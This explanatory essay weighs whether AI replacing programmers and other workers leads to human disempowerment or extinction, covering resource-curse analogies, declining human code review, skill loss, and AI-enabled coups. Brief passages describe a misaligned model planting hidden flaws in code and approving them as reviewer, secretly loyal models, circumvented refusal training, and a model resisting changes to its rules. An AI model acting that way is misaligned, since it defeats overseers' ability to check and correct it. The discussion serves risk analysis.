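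Extinction also differs from mass poverty in that the AIs would have to stop serving their owners, not only the owners' former employees. As a commenter on Grace's essay pointed out, if a single person still controlled the AIs, that person's family would have plenty to eat. Kulveit and colleagues think owners could lose control gradually too, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to supervise. Owners who approve every recommendation because they can't follow the reasoning have already lost control in practice, even if they still own the company.

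### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a related conclusion by comparing AI to oil. A *rentier state* gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its citizens' work. Its rulers can neglect the citizens because better schools, for example, don't increase oil production. Drago and Laine predict an *intelligence curse*, in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people. In their account, human rulers and executives still make the decisions, at least for a while, and may control their AIs perfectly well.

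Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs some people to run its wells, army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could do the work of the army and the ministries as well, and it would keep improving. To tell whether this resource curse is taking hold, Drago and Laine propose tracking how much government revenue comes from AI companies. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provided about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to depend on AI companies about as much as those two countries depend on oil, their incentives would have started to change.

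Oil states vary more than the word "curse" implies. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later earned similar amounts from natural resources per head, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle took the money. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, lists Oman among the states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

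Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Where a revolt was likely, as in Oman, rulers provided public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an AI-powered state, because surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolts hopeless, and a ruler who no longer feared one could cut the services. They put more trust in Norway's example. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. They add that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

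Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner acknowledge that most published studies find such an effect, but argue that very few use methods that can separate the effect of oil from its causes. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Smith and Waldner conclude that the political resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they attribute part of the pattern to survivorship bias, because researchers can study only the states that lasted. They suggest that oil may have helped new democracies survive in some regions.

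Even if the resource curse were well established, it might not carry over to AI. According to Smith and Waldner, the original theory concerned payments from foreigners that go straight to the state. AI profits would go first to companies, and a government would still have to tax them, perhaps against fierce resistance. Oil states also sell to foreign buyers who have jobs and money, and a world without paid work would have no such buyers. These differences could make matters better or worse. No oil state has ever replaced its soldiers, officials and workers all at once, so we can't tell from history what would happen to one that did.

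Some readers objected that Drago and Laine were worrying about the wrong stage. One argued that an AI that can do every job can also do the jobs in a weapons laboratory, so it would be dangerous enough to kill people before they had time to become politically irrelevant. Laine accepted that the intelligence curse will never arrive if a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2027, but argued that somebody should work on the slower danger in case that doesn't happen. Another reader thought coups and propaganda were much more likely causes of lost control than lost wages. The reply was that coups become easier when a society no longer needs most of its members, so the economic change still matters even if it isn't the direct cause.

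### One issue or two

Grace reaches the link by starting from the usual argument for extinction risk, which is that people will build AIs that do everything better than they can, let these AIs act independently, and fail to give them the right goals. Such AIs could eradicate humanity on purpose, but she regards this as an unusual way to use superior ability. People normally get what they want by earning salaries, investing, forming alliances and persuading others. AIs with different goals could beat them at all of these, leaving people without resources even if nobody attacked them.

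On this view, unemployment is the most visible part of a wider loss of human influence. Grace concedes that if people lost only their jobs and kept their other sources of influence, the result would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. But she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at politics and persuasion. She compares asking whether someone fears unemployment or extinction more to asking whether a driver wears a seatbelt to avoid flying through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

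She also accepts that either can occur without the other. If people built AI that cared about them in the right way, they could all lose their jobs and live well. An extremely capable AI could also exterminate people who were still employed. She claims that the two coincide in many likely cases, which is weaker than "basically the same issue", the phrase she uses near the start. Her claim also concerns people who can't compete with AI at anything. Losing one kind of work to AI is weak evidence that a person will lose the rest of their influence, because a coding agent that puts a programmer out of work may be hopeless at politics, and the programmer can still vote, organise and look for another job.

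Grace's argument depends on AIs having goals of their own, while Kulveit and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion with obedient AIs. If Grace is right, solving alignment would remove most of the danger, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could solve it and still lose control of the institutions that decide what the AIs do.

Whittlestone presents a more cautious version of the argument, based on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and lists some of the assumptions it depends on. AI must be able to do most mental work better than people, companies must actually automate the large majority of valuable work, and people must fail to keep high-level control over the AIs in the economy. She calls these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable. One of her readers rejected the first, arguing that nobody can list all the mental work people might do. Reading didn't exist ten thousand years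 ago, programming didn't exist five hundred years ago, and people with AI may invent more kinds of work.

According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks that much of today's work may never be automated, because it isn't important enough to growth to be worth the computing power. But labour's share of income still converges to zero in his model, so people could keep their jobs and still lose most of their economic influence.

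Whittlestone's most useful distinction is between income and power. A guaranteed payment from the state could give everyone enough to live on while leaving them no say in how the economy develops. She therefore asks whether people should keep certain jobs in politics or infrastructure so that humanity stays in control, even if AI would do them better. If control is the concern, which jobs people lose matters more than how many.

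### Can people live without selling their work?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, rejected the link between unemployment and extinction in a debate there. He argued that people who own land don't need anyone to hire them. They could grow their own food or buy a cheap robot to farm it for them, and if AI made most goods cheaper, they could trade their land for more than before. He also thought people misunderstood comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his view, AI becomes an existential threat when it takes property by force. He said calling this "unemployment" was like calling a war unemployment because the two armies could have traded instead.

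Comparative advantage is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a person and an AI can each produce either software or care for the elderly, in the following amounts per hour:

| | Units of code | Units of care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person | 1 | 2 |
| AI | 100 | 20 |

The AI is better at both code and care. But to provide one more unit of care, the AI gives up five units of code, while a person gives up only half a unit. If ten people each move one hour from code to care, they produce 10 fewer units of code and 20 more of care. If the AI moves one hour from care to code, it produces 100 more units of code and 20 fewer of care. Society then has as much care as before and 90 more units of code, so it can gain from employing people.

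Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If anyone can rent the AI for €1 an hour, and it provides twenty units of care in that time, each unit costs €0.05. A person who provides two units in an hour can charge at most €0.10 for them, since a customer would otherwise rent the AI. That is ten times the €0.01 she would earn from an hour of writing code, but she still makes only €1 in a ten-hour day. If food and housing cost €20 a day, she will starve even though she works full time.

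The €0.10 ceiling depends on how scarce AI is. Restrepo finds that wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the person's work, meaning what that computing power could earn elsewhere. If customers will pay €1 for each unit of code and there aren't enough chips to meet demand, an hour of AI is worth €100. The person's hour of care is then worth up to €10. More chips would push her wage down again, unless new uses for AI kept raising the value of each hour of AI.

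Many people would also pay more for a human carer or teacher than for an AI, which would raise the wage above the ceiling. Drago and Laine accept that parents may prefer human teachers, but ask who would pay for the schools. A preference for human work supports wages only if the people with that preference can afford to pay for it.

Habryka's argument is strongest here, because wages aren't the only source of money. If the carer owns a field that she can let for €30 a day, she can pay for her food and housing and save €10 a day without working. Shares in an AI company could support her in the same way, so falling wages alone would not make her poor.

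Most people don't own enough to live on without wages. One participant in the debate estimated that the poorest 55% of people own about 1% of the world's capital. People with no land or shares would die on a wage of €0.10 an hour unless someone helped them. Habryka answered that even this would not be an existential risk, since people with property would survive. He is right about the definition, but billions of deaths would still be a catastrophe on the largest scale, and most of them would result directly from the loss of wages. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a common view in which both existential catastrophe and mass death are avoided, and people remain in a largely automated economy as owners and consumers. Billions of people could take part in that economy only if they already owned something or received money from those who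 did.

### Who protects the owner

The carer's €30 depends on someone making the tenant pay. At present a land registry records that the field is hers, and a court can send people to evict a tenant who refuses. If AIs replace the clerks, judges and bailiffs, her ownership depends on those AIs following the law. A participant in the LessWrong debate concluded that property rights would at least require the AIs enforcing them to be aligned.

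Habryka expects superhuman AIs not to respect property because many owners would refuse to sell what the AIs needed, taking it would be easier than buying it, and large projects are simpler when nobody has to keep the planet habitable. Another participant replied that people who could make AIs respect property could probably also make them obey other laws, including one that guaranteed help for the poor. If so, property would be secure mainly in the worlds where people needed it least. But a government whose AIs enforced every property right might still refuse to help people who owned nothing, and alignment would then protect only those with property.

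Owners can also lose influence even when the law protects all their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution rich and politically dominant, but they lost power to entrepreneurs whose wealth grew faster. People who own land and shares in an economy run by AI could lose power in the same way.

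Some legal scholars want to build human ownership into an AI economy. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new type of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property and sign contracts, and a court could confiscate its assets if it broke the law. Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that the state could tax an A-corp and share out the money. They also expect law-abiding A-corps to help defend the legal order they profit from.

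The proposal would make ownership easier to trace, but enforcing it depends on the state still being able to confiscate the assets of a company that disobeys, and on citizens still being able to influence the state. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would lose both of these powers. Habryka's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that lost wages alone lead to extinction, but not against the broader claim that people's work supports the institutions that protect their property. Police officers and soldiers are workers too, and a government that replaces them removes people who might have refused to seize the field.

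### From programmers to the whole workforce

Programming jobs are far too few for their loss to set off any of this. The 1.78 million software developers and programmers in the United States made up about 1.1% of employment in May 2025. That share assumes a total of about 156 million jobs, which is implied by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), where 6.4 million construction and extraction jobs are 4.1% of employment. Data USA's *Software developers* gives a broader count of about 2.02 million developers for 2024, which would be roughly 1.3% of the same total.

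Developers earn about $148,000 a year on average, a little over twice the national average of $69,770, so they account for a larger share of the country's wages than of its jobs. Together they receive about $250 billion a year, or 2.3% of all wages. If AI took all their jobs and none of that money reached other workers, labour's share of the economy would fall from about 60% to 58.6%. Companies would still need customers, and the government would still need taxpayers and soldiers.

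The argument holds only if AI takes over most paid work, including much of the work of government. Employment figures for programmers don't show that this has begun. The number of developers is still growing, and the clearest losses are among beginners, who already had little economic or political power.

The loss of software jobs could still be the start of broader job losses. If Erdil and colleagues are right, an AI that could do a programmer's whole job could do nearly everything people do at a computer. Office workers provide a large share of most governments' tax revenue. Manual work might last longer. Drago and Laine expect that people may keep earning money from it until robots improve. Construction and extraction alone employ almost four times as many Americans as software development.

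## Programmers as a check on software and on their employers

A society could keep nearly all its jobs and still lose the protection that a few of them provide. Whittlestone asked whether people should keep certain jobs so that humanity stays in control. Programming might be one of them, for two reasons. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software that somebody has to be able to read, test and repair. Large software projects also need many engineers, who can object, leak documents or resign if their employer wants something they think is wrong.

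One worry is that as AI writes more code, people will review less of it and employers will train fewer juniors, until too few experts understand the software well enough to notice a fault or take over in an emergency. There is good evidence that people are reviewing a smaller share of the code, but the shortage of experts is still a forecast.

### More code and less reading

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can read before someone merges it into the shared code. Developers merged 43.2 million of these a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). *Ninety Million Pull Requests* reports that the figure was 90 million by 2026, and that GitHub's technology chief attributed the growth to AI agents. Agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in March 2026, up from about 4 million six months earlier, according to an estimate from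 The Information relayed by Claw Times (2026). In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub says that Copilot carries out more than one in five code reviews on the site, but this measures how much code AI checks, not how much it writes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on human review. It follows 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged changes within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The paper's main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46.

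The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by giving the work to AI:

| Share of changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

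If these shares hold for the average developer, the number of her changes that drew a human comment rose only from about eight a month to nine, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from about two to fourteen. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read each time. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments, so reviewers weren't more careless with AI's work than with people's.

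This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and a public target, so its experience may be extreme. Public projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI, where a loss of understanding could matter most. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among heavily automated contributors, or "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain how low it was.

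### What flat merge and revert rates can show

Less review should lead to worse software if reviewers were catching serious faults. He and colleagues looked for a decline in quality using two rates. The *merge rate*, the share of proposed changes that developers accept, drifted down from 91% to 85%. The *revert rate*, the share of changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the same code. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo more code if it had failed at once.

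The merge rate is the weaker of the two measures. It once reflected colleagues' judgement, but when an AI or a hurried reviewer approves most changes, a high rate may only mean that approval is easy to get.

The revert rate reflects only faults that someone notices. If nobody spots that the bank's bill-splitting feature accepts negative amounts, the change stays in place until a thief finds the flaw. The rate can also fall while the number of faults rises. At this company, each developer's reverts grew 1.4-fold and total changes 1.8-fold, which is like going from 5 reverts in 100 changes to 7 in 180. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old ones or AI's own. He and his colleagues say that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

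Other studies disagree about whether AI makes code harder to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment, found no penalty when developers later worked on code others had written with AI. A January 2026 study cited in GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* found more repetition, and more shortcuts that make later work harder, in agents' code than in people's. Reviewers nevertheless felt better about approving the agents' code.

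### Whether programmers still learn

Programmers learn partly by making mistakes and working out what went wrong. To see whether AI interferes with this, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 programmers to write two small programs with Trio, a code library none had used. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme. They randomly gave half the participants an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution, while the others had only instructions and web search. After up to 35 minutes of work, everyone took a quiz without AI.

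The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if AI had no effect. Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The groups differed most on debugging questions, which test the skill needed to find faults in AI-written code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the typical participant with AI, so the group without AI had more practice at fixing errors.

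Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who delegated everything to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

The experiment covered one library and about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over a career. None of the participants had a job that depended on learning Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The result is therefore better evidence about programmers learning a new tool than about beginners learning the trade. Shen and Tamkin expect that coding agents, which require less of the user than a chat assistant does, would harm learning more.

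An experiment with agents fits that expectation. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses with unusual rules. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the rest had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. With an agent, novices understood less of their code than experts did, but it was just as accurate, so a manager who judged them by their output could not have told them apart.

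AI can also teach. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Part of the benefit remained a week later. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate results but lowered later scores without it, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. These results are compatible if AI helps people learn when they ask for explanations but hinders their learning when they ask for answers. A company that tells its engineers to double their output is likely to push them towards asking for answers.

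Supervised tests might identify the programmers who have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of letting AI replace practice improved more slowly, except for those on teams for elite contests. Qualifying for these contests may screen out people who depend on AI, though the study can't rule out that elite programmers would have improved anyway.

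### How slowly expertise would disappear

Suppose a bank has 100 engineers who could repair its payment system if every AI tool failed. Each year 5% of them leave and five juniors become skilled enough to replace them, so the number stays at 100. If the bank cuts junior hiring by 40%, about the fall that Raymond and Dillon found at firms that bought Copilot because of their review, only three juniors a year become skilled enough, and after ten years the bank has about 84 such engineers. If reliance on AI also keeps one of those three juniors from learning enough each year, it has about 76.

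The numbers are invented, but they show why a decline could go unnoticed. For several years the bank would have nearly as many experts as before while saving money on training. It couldn't reverse the decline quickly, because a junior hired in the tenth year would need years of practice. But a slow decline gives employers time to act, and a bank may not need 100 such engineers.

Large firms are still hiring experienced developers, which is a fair reason to doubt that any shortage is near. This hiring is less reassuring about the long run, because a company that trains a junior developer may lose her to a rival, so each company does best if the others do the training. If experts became scarce, their pay would rise and give more people a reason to learn the skill, but this correction could take most of a decade.

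None of these studies shows that lost skill has caused a serious failure. The experiments measured quiz answers and small exercises, and the company records didn't include outages. To show this, an investigation would have to find that a fault did serious damage, that people with the skills of an earlier generation would have caught it, and that such people were missing because of reliance on AI. A fault in AI-written code wouldn't be enough evidence, because people also write faulty code.

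### Can machines do the checking?

Almost all programmers have given up reading the machine instructions that a *compiler* produces from their code. They lose nothing important by skipping them, because a compiler follows fixed rules and its input is an exact program that people can still read. An AI agent starts from a loose request, such as "let customers split the bill", and has to decide what that means, so someone has to check that decision as well as the code.

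AI could do much of this checking, and it may already be better than a tired reviewer at finding ordinary bugs. Anthropic's partners, for example, used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws in existing software. Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of serious faults and an AI reviewer 80%. The AI working alone lets through half as many faults as the person. If they miss different faults, together they let through only

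0.4 × 0.2 = 8%.

A second AI reviewer would also help, but only if its mistakes differed from the first's. Copies of one model probably miss many of the same faults, and a model that reviews its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a fault. A misaligned model would be a worse problem, because it could hide something in its code and then approve that code as the reviewer. Research on how well automated reviewers perform has only just begun, according to He and colleagues.

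A *formal proof* offers a stronger guarantee. A computer checks a mathematical argument that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, including those no tester thought of. A bank could prove that the diners' shares always add up to the bill and that no share is below zero. Nobody would then need to read the code to be sure of those two facts, whether a person or a misaligned AI wrote it. But if the specification didn't rule out negative amounts, the proof could succeed and the thief could still collect his money. People would therefore need to read the specification instead of the code, and many things they want from software, such as fairness to customers, are hard to specify exactly. Proofs would be most useful for small, critical components with a precise purpose.

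### Why an employer needs willing engineers

Reading code also lets engineers discover what their employer is doing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer need those people's cooperation.

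The report applies the same reasoning to AI companies. Their leaders could build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to the leaders, and such systems might later run a country's military robots. If human engineers write the training program, prepare the data and examine the results, any of them might expose the plan. If AI does this work, the leaders may need only a few trusted people.

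Suppose each engineer on an illegal project has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 100 engineers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

With five engineers, the probability is only about 0.10. Real engineers aren't independent, since an employer can choose loyal ones and show each only a small part of the project. Even so, a large staff makes a secret harder to keep.

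This check depends on who does an AI company's most sensitive work, not on how many programmers a country employs. Mass layoffs at banks and retailers would barely affect it, but an AI company could remove it without dismissing anyone by giving that work to agents. Engineers who no longer read what the agents wrote would have nothing to report. Their threat to resign would also be less effective if the company could carry on without them, much as strikes would be in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

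Refusal has never been a reliable check, because others may agree to do the work. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

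### Training models to refuse

AI systems could take over programmers' role as a check if developers trained them to refuse unlawful orders. A model that refused to help with a coup might be more dependable than a frightened employee, since it has no salary to lose or family to protect. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, but people can sometimes get round this training, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed.

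Copies of a model are also likely to respond alike to an illegal order, so all of them may refuse or all may obey. Among a hundred engineers given the same order, some may comply while one calls a journalist. The leaders of the company that trains the model are best placed to remove this check, because they could order a version without the refusals. A model trained to refuse could also mistake a lawful order for an illegal one, and a model that resisted any change to its own rules would be harder to correct if it turned out to be misaligned.

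To guard against this, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several outside parties. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. One corrupted model would then no longer control every critical system, which would restore some of the independence that a large human staff provides. But the audits would still need people who understand the systems and whom the company's leaders can't easily replace.

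### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest recent example of AI staff using their influence is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies had signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). According to Nolan, they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, a weaker request than the immediate slowdown in CNN's headline.

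OpenAI responded with a statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company publicly agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools for doing so. It set no date and accepted no limit on its own work.

OpenAI's pause in training is poor evidence that the letter worked. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause. OpenAI had revealed the breach a week before the letter. Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter may have made that easier to say, but the breach would have given him a reason to say it even without the letter.

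The letter's signatories appealed to the government rather than refusing to work, and senior executives signed alongside their staff, so most employees probably risked little by signing. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what engineers could do against their leaders' wishes. Their influence in such a conflict would depend on how hard they are to replace, and their employers are trying to automate their work.

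## What job losses would do to the politics of AI, and which policies address both problems

Programmers who lose their influence inside a company can still vote, protest and join a union, as can the office workers who might lose their jobs after them. Their reaction could make a catastrophe more likely if it leaves countries too unstable to cope with dangerous AI, or less likely if it gives governments a reason to restrain the companies that build it.

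### How job losses could make a crisis worse

Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which mass unemployment is one of several harms that combine. She calls this scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER is an acronym for the harms. In it, a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes that would have paid for it, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

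The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and protests and riots follow. Years of fake videos and propaganda have divided people so deeply that efforts to restore order fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this story, job loss makes the aftermath of the attack worse, though it doesn't cause the attack. A family with a salary and some savings can get through a month of disruption more easily than one that has lived on inadequate state payments for years. A government that has lost much of its income tax also has less money for repairs.

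Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is much weaker evidence that the world could not recover. The scenario also includes no estimate of how much each harm contributes. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster even with full employment, so job loss might matter a great deal or very little.

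In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred describe three other ways rapid automation could increase existential risk. Unemployment among educated people could leave more of them willing to use AI for attacks. Economic instability could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international agreements on AI harder to reach. It could also increase tension between countries, and with it the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

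The danger from educated attackers is the one that most directly concerns programmers. If 100,000 of them lost their jobs and one in 10,000 became willing to attack a hospital's computers, there would be ten more skilled attackers. That could be serious if such attacks still require a programmer, but would make little difference if an AI agent lets almost anyone carry them out. Sterri and Skjelbred rely here on studies of terrorism and political violence in general, so nobody knows whether unemployed programmers would behave this way.

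### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best historical evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from English farming. Threshing, which separates grain from the rest of the plant, used to provide up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots, which spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities.

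*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to find out how much the machines contributed to the riots. It locates the machines using farm surveys and newspaper advertisements for farms and equipment. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Places with machines might have differed in other ways, and farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying one. Caprettini and Voth therefore used a difference that neither farmers nor rioters controlled, the soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and the type of soil influenced where farmers grew it. A parish entirely on heavy clay had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no such soil, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each machine caused

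0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. At that rate, the average parish's 0.062 recorded machines would have produced about 0.4 riots, but the actual average was 0.31. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 10, and the lower end is more believable. The method would also mislead if clay soil affected labourers' lives in some other way, such as through the size of farms. But the evidence that machines contributed to the riots is fairly strong, because the simple comparison and the soil comparison both link machines to more riots.

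Machines were far from the only cause. Only about 5% of parishes had a machine on record, and roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none, though the records certainly missed many machines. The harvest had been poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry". Machines also had a stronger effect where landowners had enclosed common land, which left labourers with little to live on except wages.

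Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. That is encouraging for programmers, who can often move to related occupations.

The army eventually suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The rioters may still have slowed the technology's spread. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier discussion paper version of the study, reported that new technology and patents spread more slowly for decades in the areas where people had rioted. The abstract of the published version doesn't repeat this claim, so the claim deserves less confidence than the link between machines and riots.

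### Robots and the 2016 election

People who lose out to machines can also express their anger by voting. The 2016 US presidential election provides a test, because industrial robots had spread much further in some regions than in others. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found significantly higher support for Donald Trump in local labour markets that were more exposed to robots. They compared this explanation with others, including import competition and offshoring.

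They also estimated that if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small shift in votes would have changed the result. The estimate also assumes that nothing else about those places would have been different without the robots.

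Trump's campaign blamed lost factory jobs mainly on trade and immigration and did not promise to restrict robots, so the voters' reaction changed who governed the country but did not lead to limits on the technology. People who lose work to AI might likewise support a politician who blames foreigners and has no interest in AI safety.

### Would programmers react in the same way?

Programmers have much more to fall back on than farm labourers did in 1830. They are well paid, and many have savings and skills that other employers want. They also have the vote, which most farm labourers lacked. Programmers therefore seem unlikely to riot, at least while other well-paid work exists.

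The job losses so far are also hard to organise around. Companies have mostly cut junior hiring, and graduates who never get a job have no colleagues to strike with. Sterri and Skjelbred expect slow displacement to produce less protest than a sudden shock, because people may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Slow displacement also gives governments time to make small concessions.

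Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences sees more potential for resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he notes that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers displaced in the past. He also points out that people react to what they believe caused a layoff, whether or not they are right. If so, an employer that blames ordinary cost-cutting on AI could create hostility towards AI over layoffs it didn't cause.

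### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička's main criticism is that accounts such as Kasirzadeh's and *Gradual Disempowerment* treat people as spectators. In these accounts, each harm makes the next one worse, and little counteracts the process. Yet workers have repeatedly organised to resist new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

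Jedlička argues that resistance could begin before AI can replace most people, because expectations can change events by themselves. If customers withdraw their money because they believe a bank is about to fail, the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, people who believe that superhuman AI is near may demand laws that delay or prevent it. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development of AI.

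The criticism is fair, but it applies less well to Kasirzadeh's scenario, which includes riots and wars, than to a story of smooth decline. In her scenario, this unrest only adds to the damage. Jedlička's own examples show why resistance might fail, since the Luddites had little lasting effect. He accepts that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also expects groups that depend on AI for their income to defend it. His argument is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control without a fight, but it gives little reason to expect them to win.

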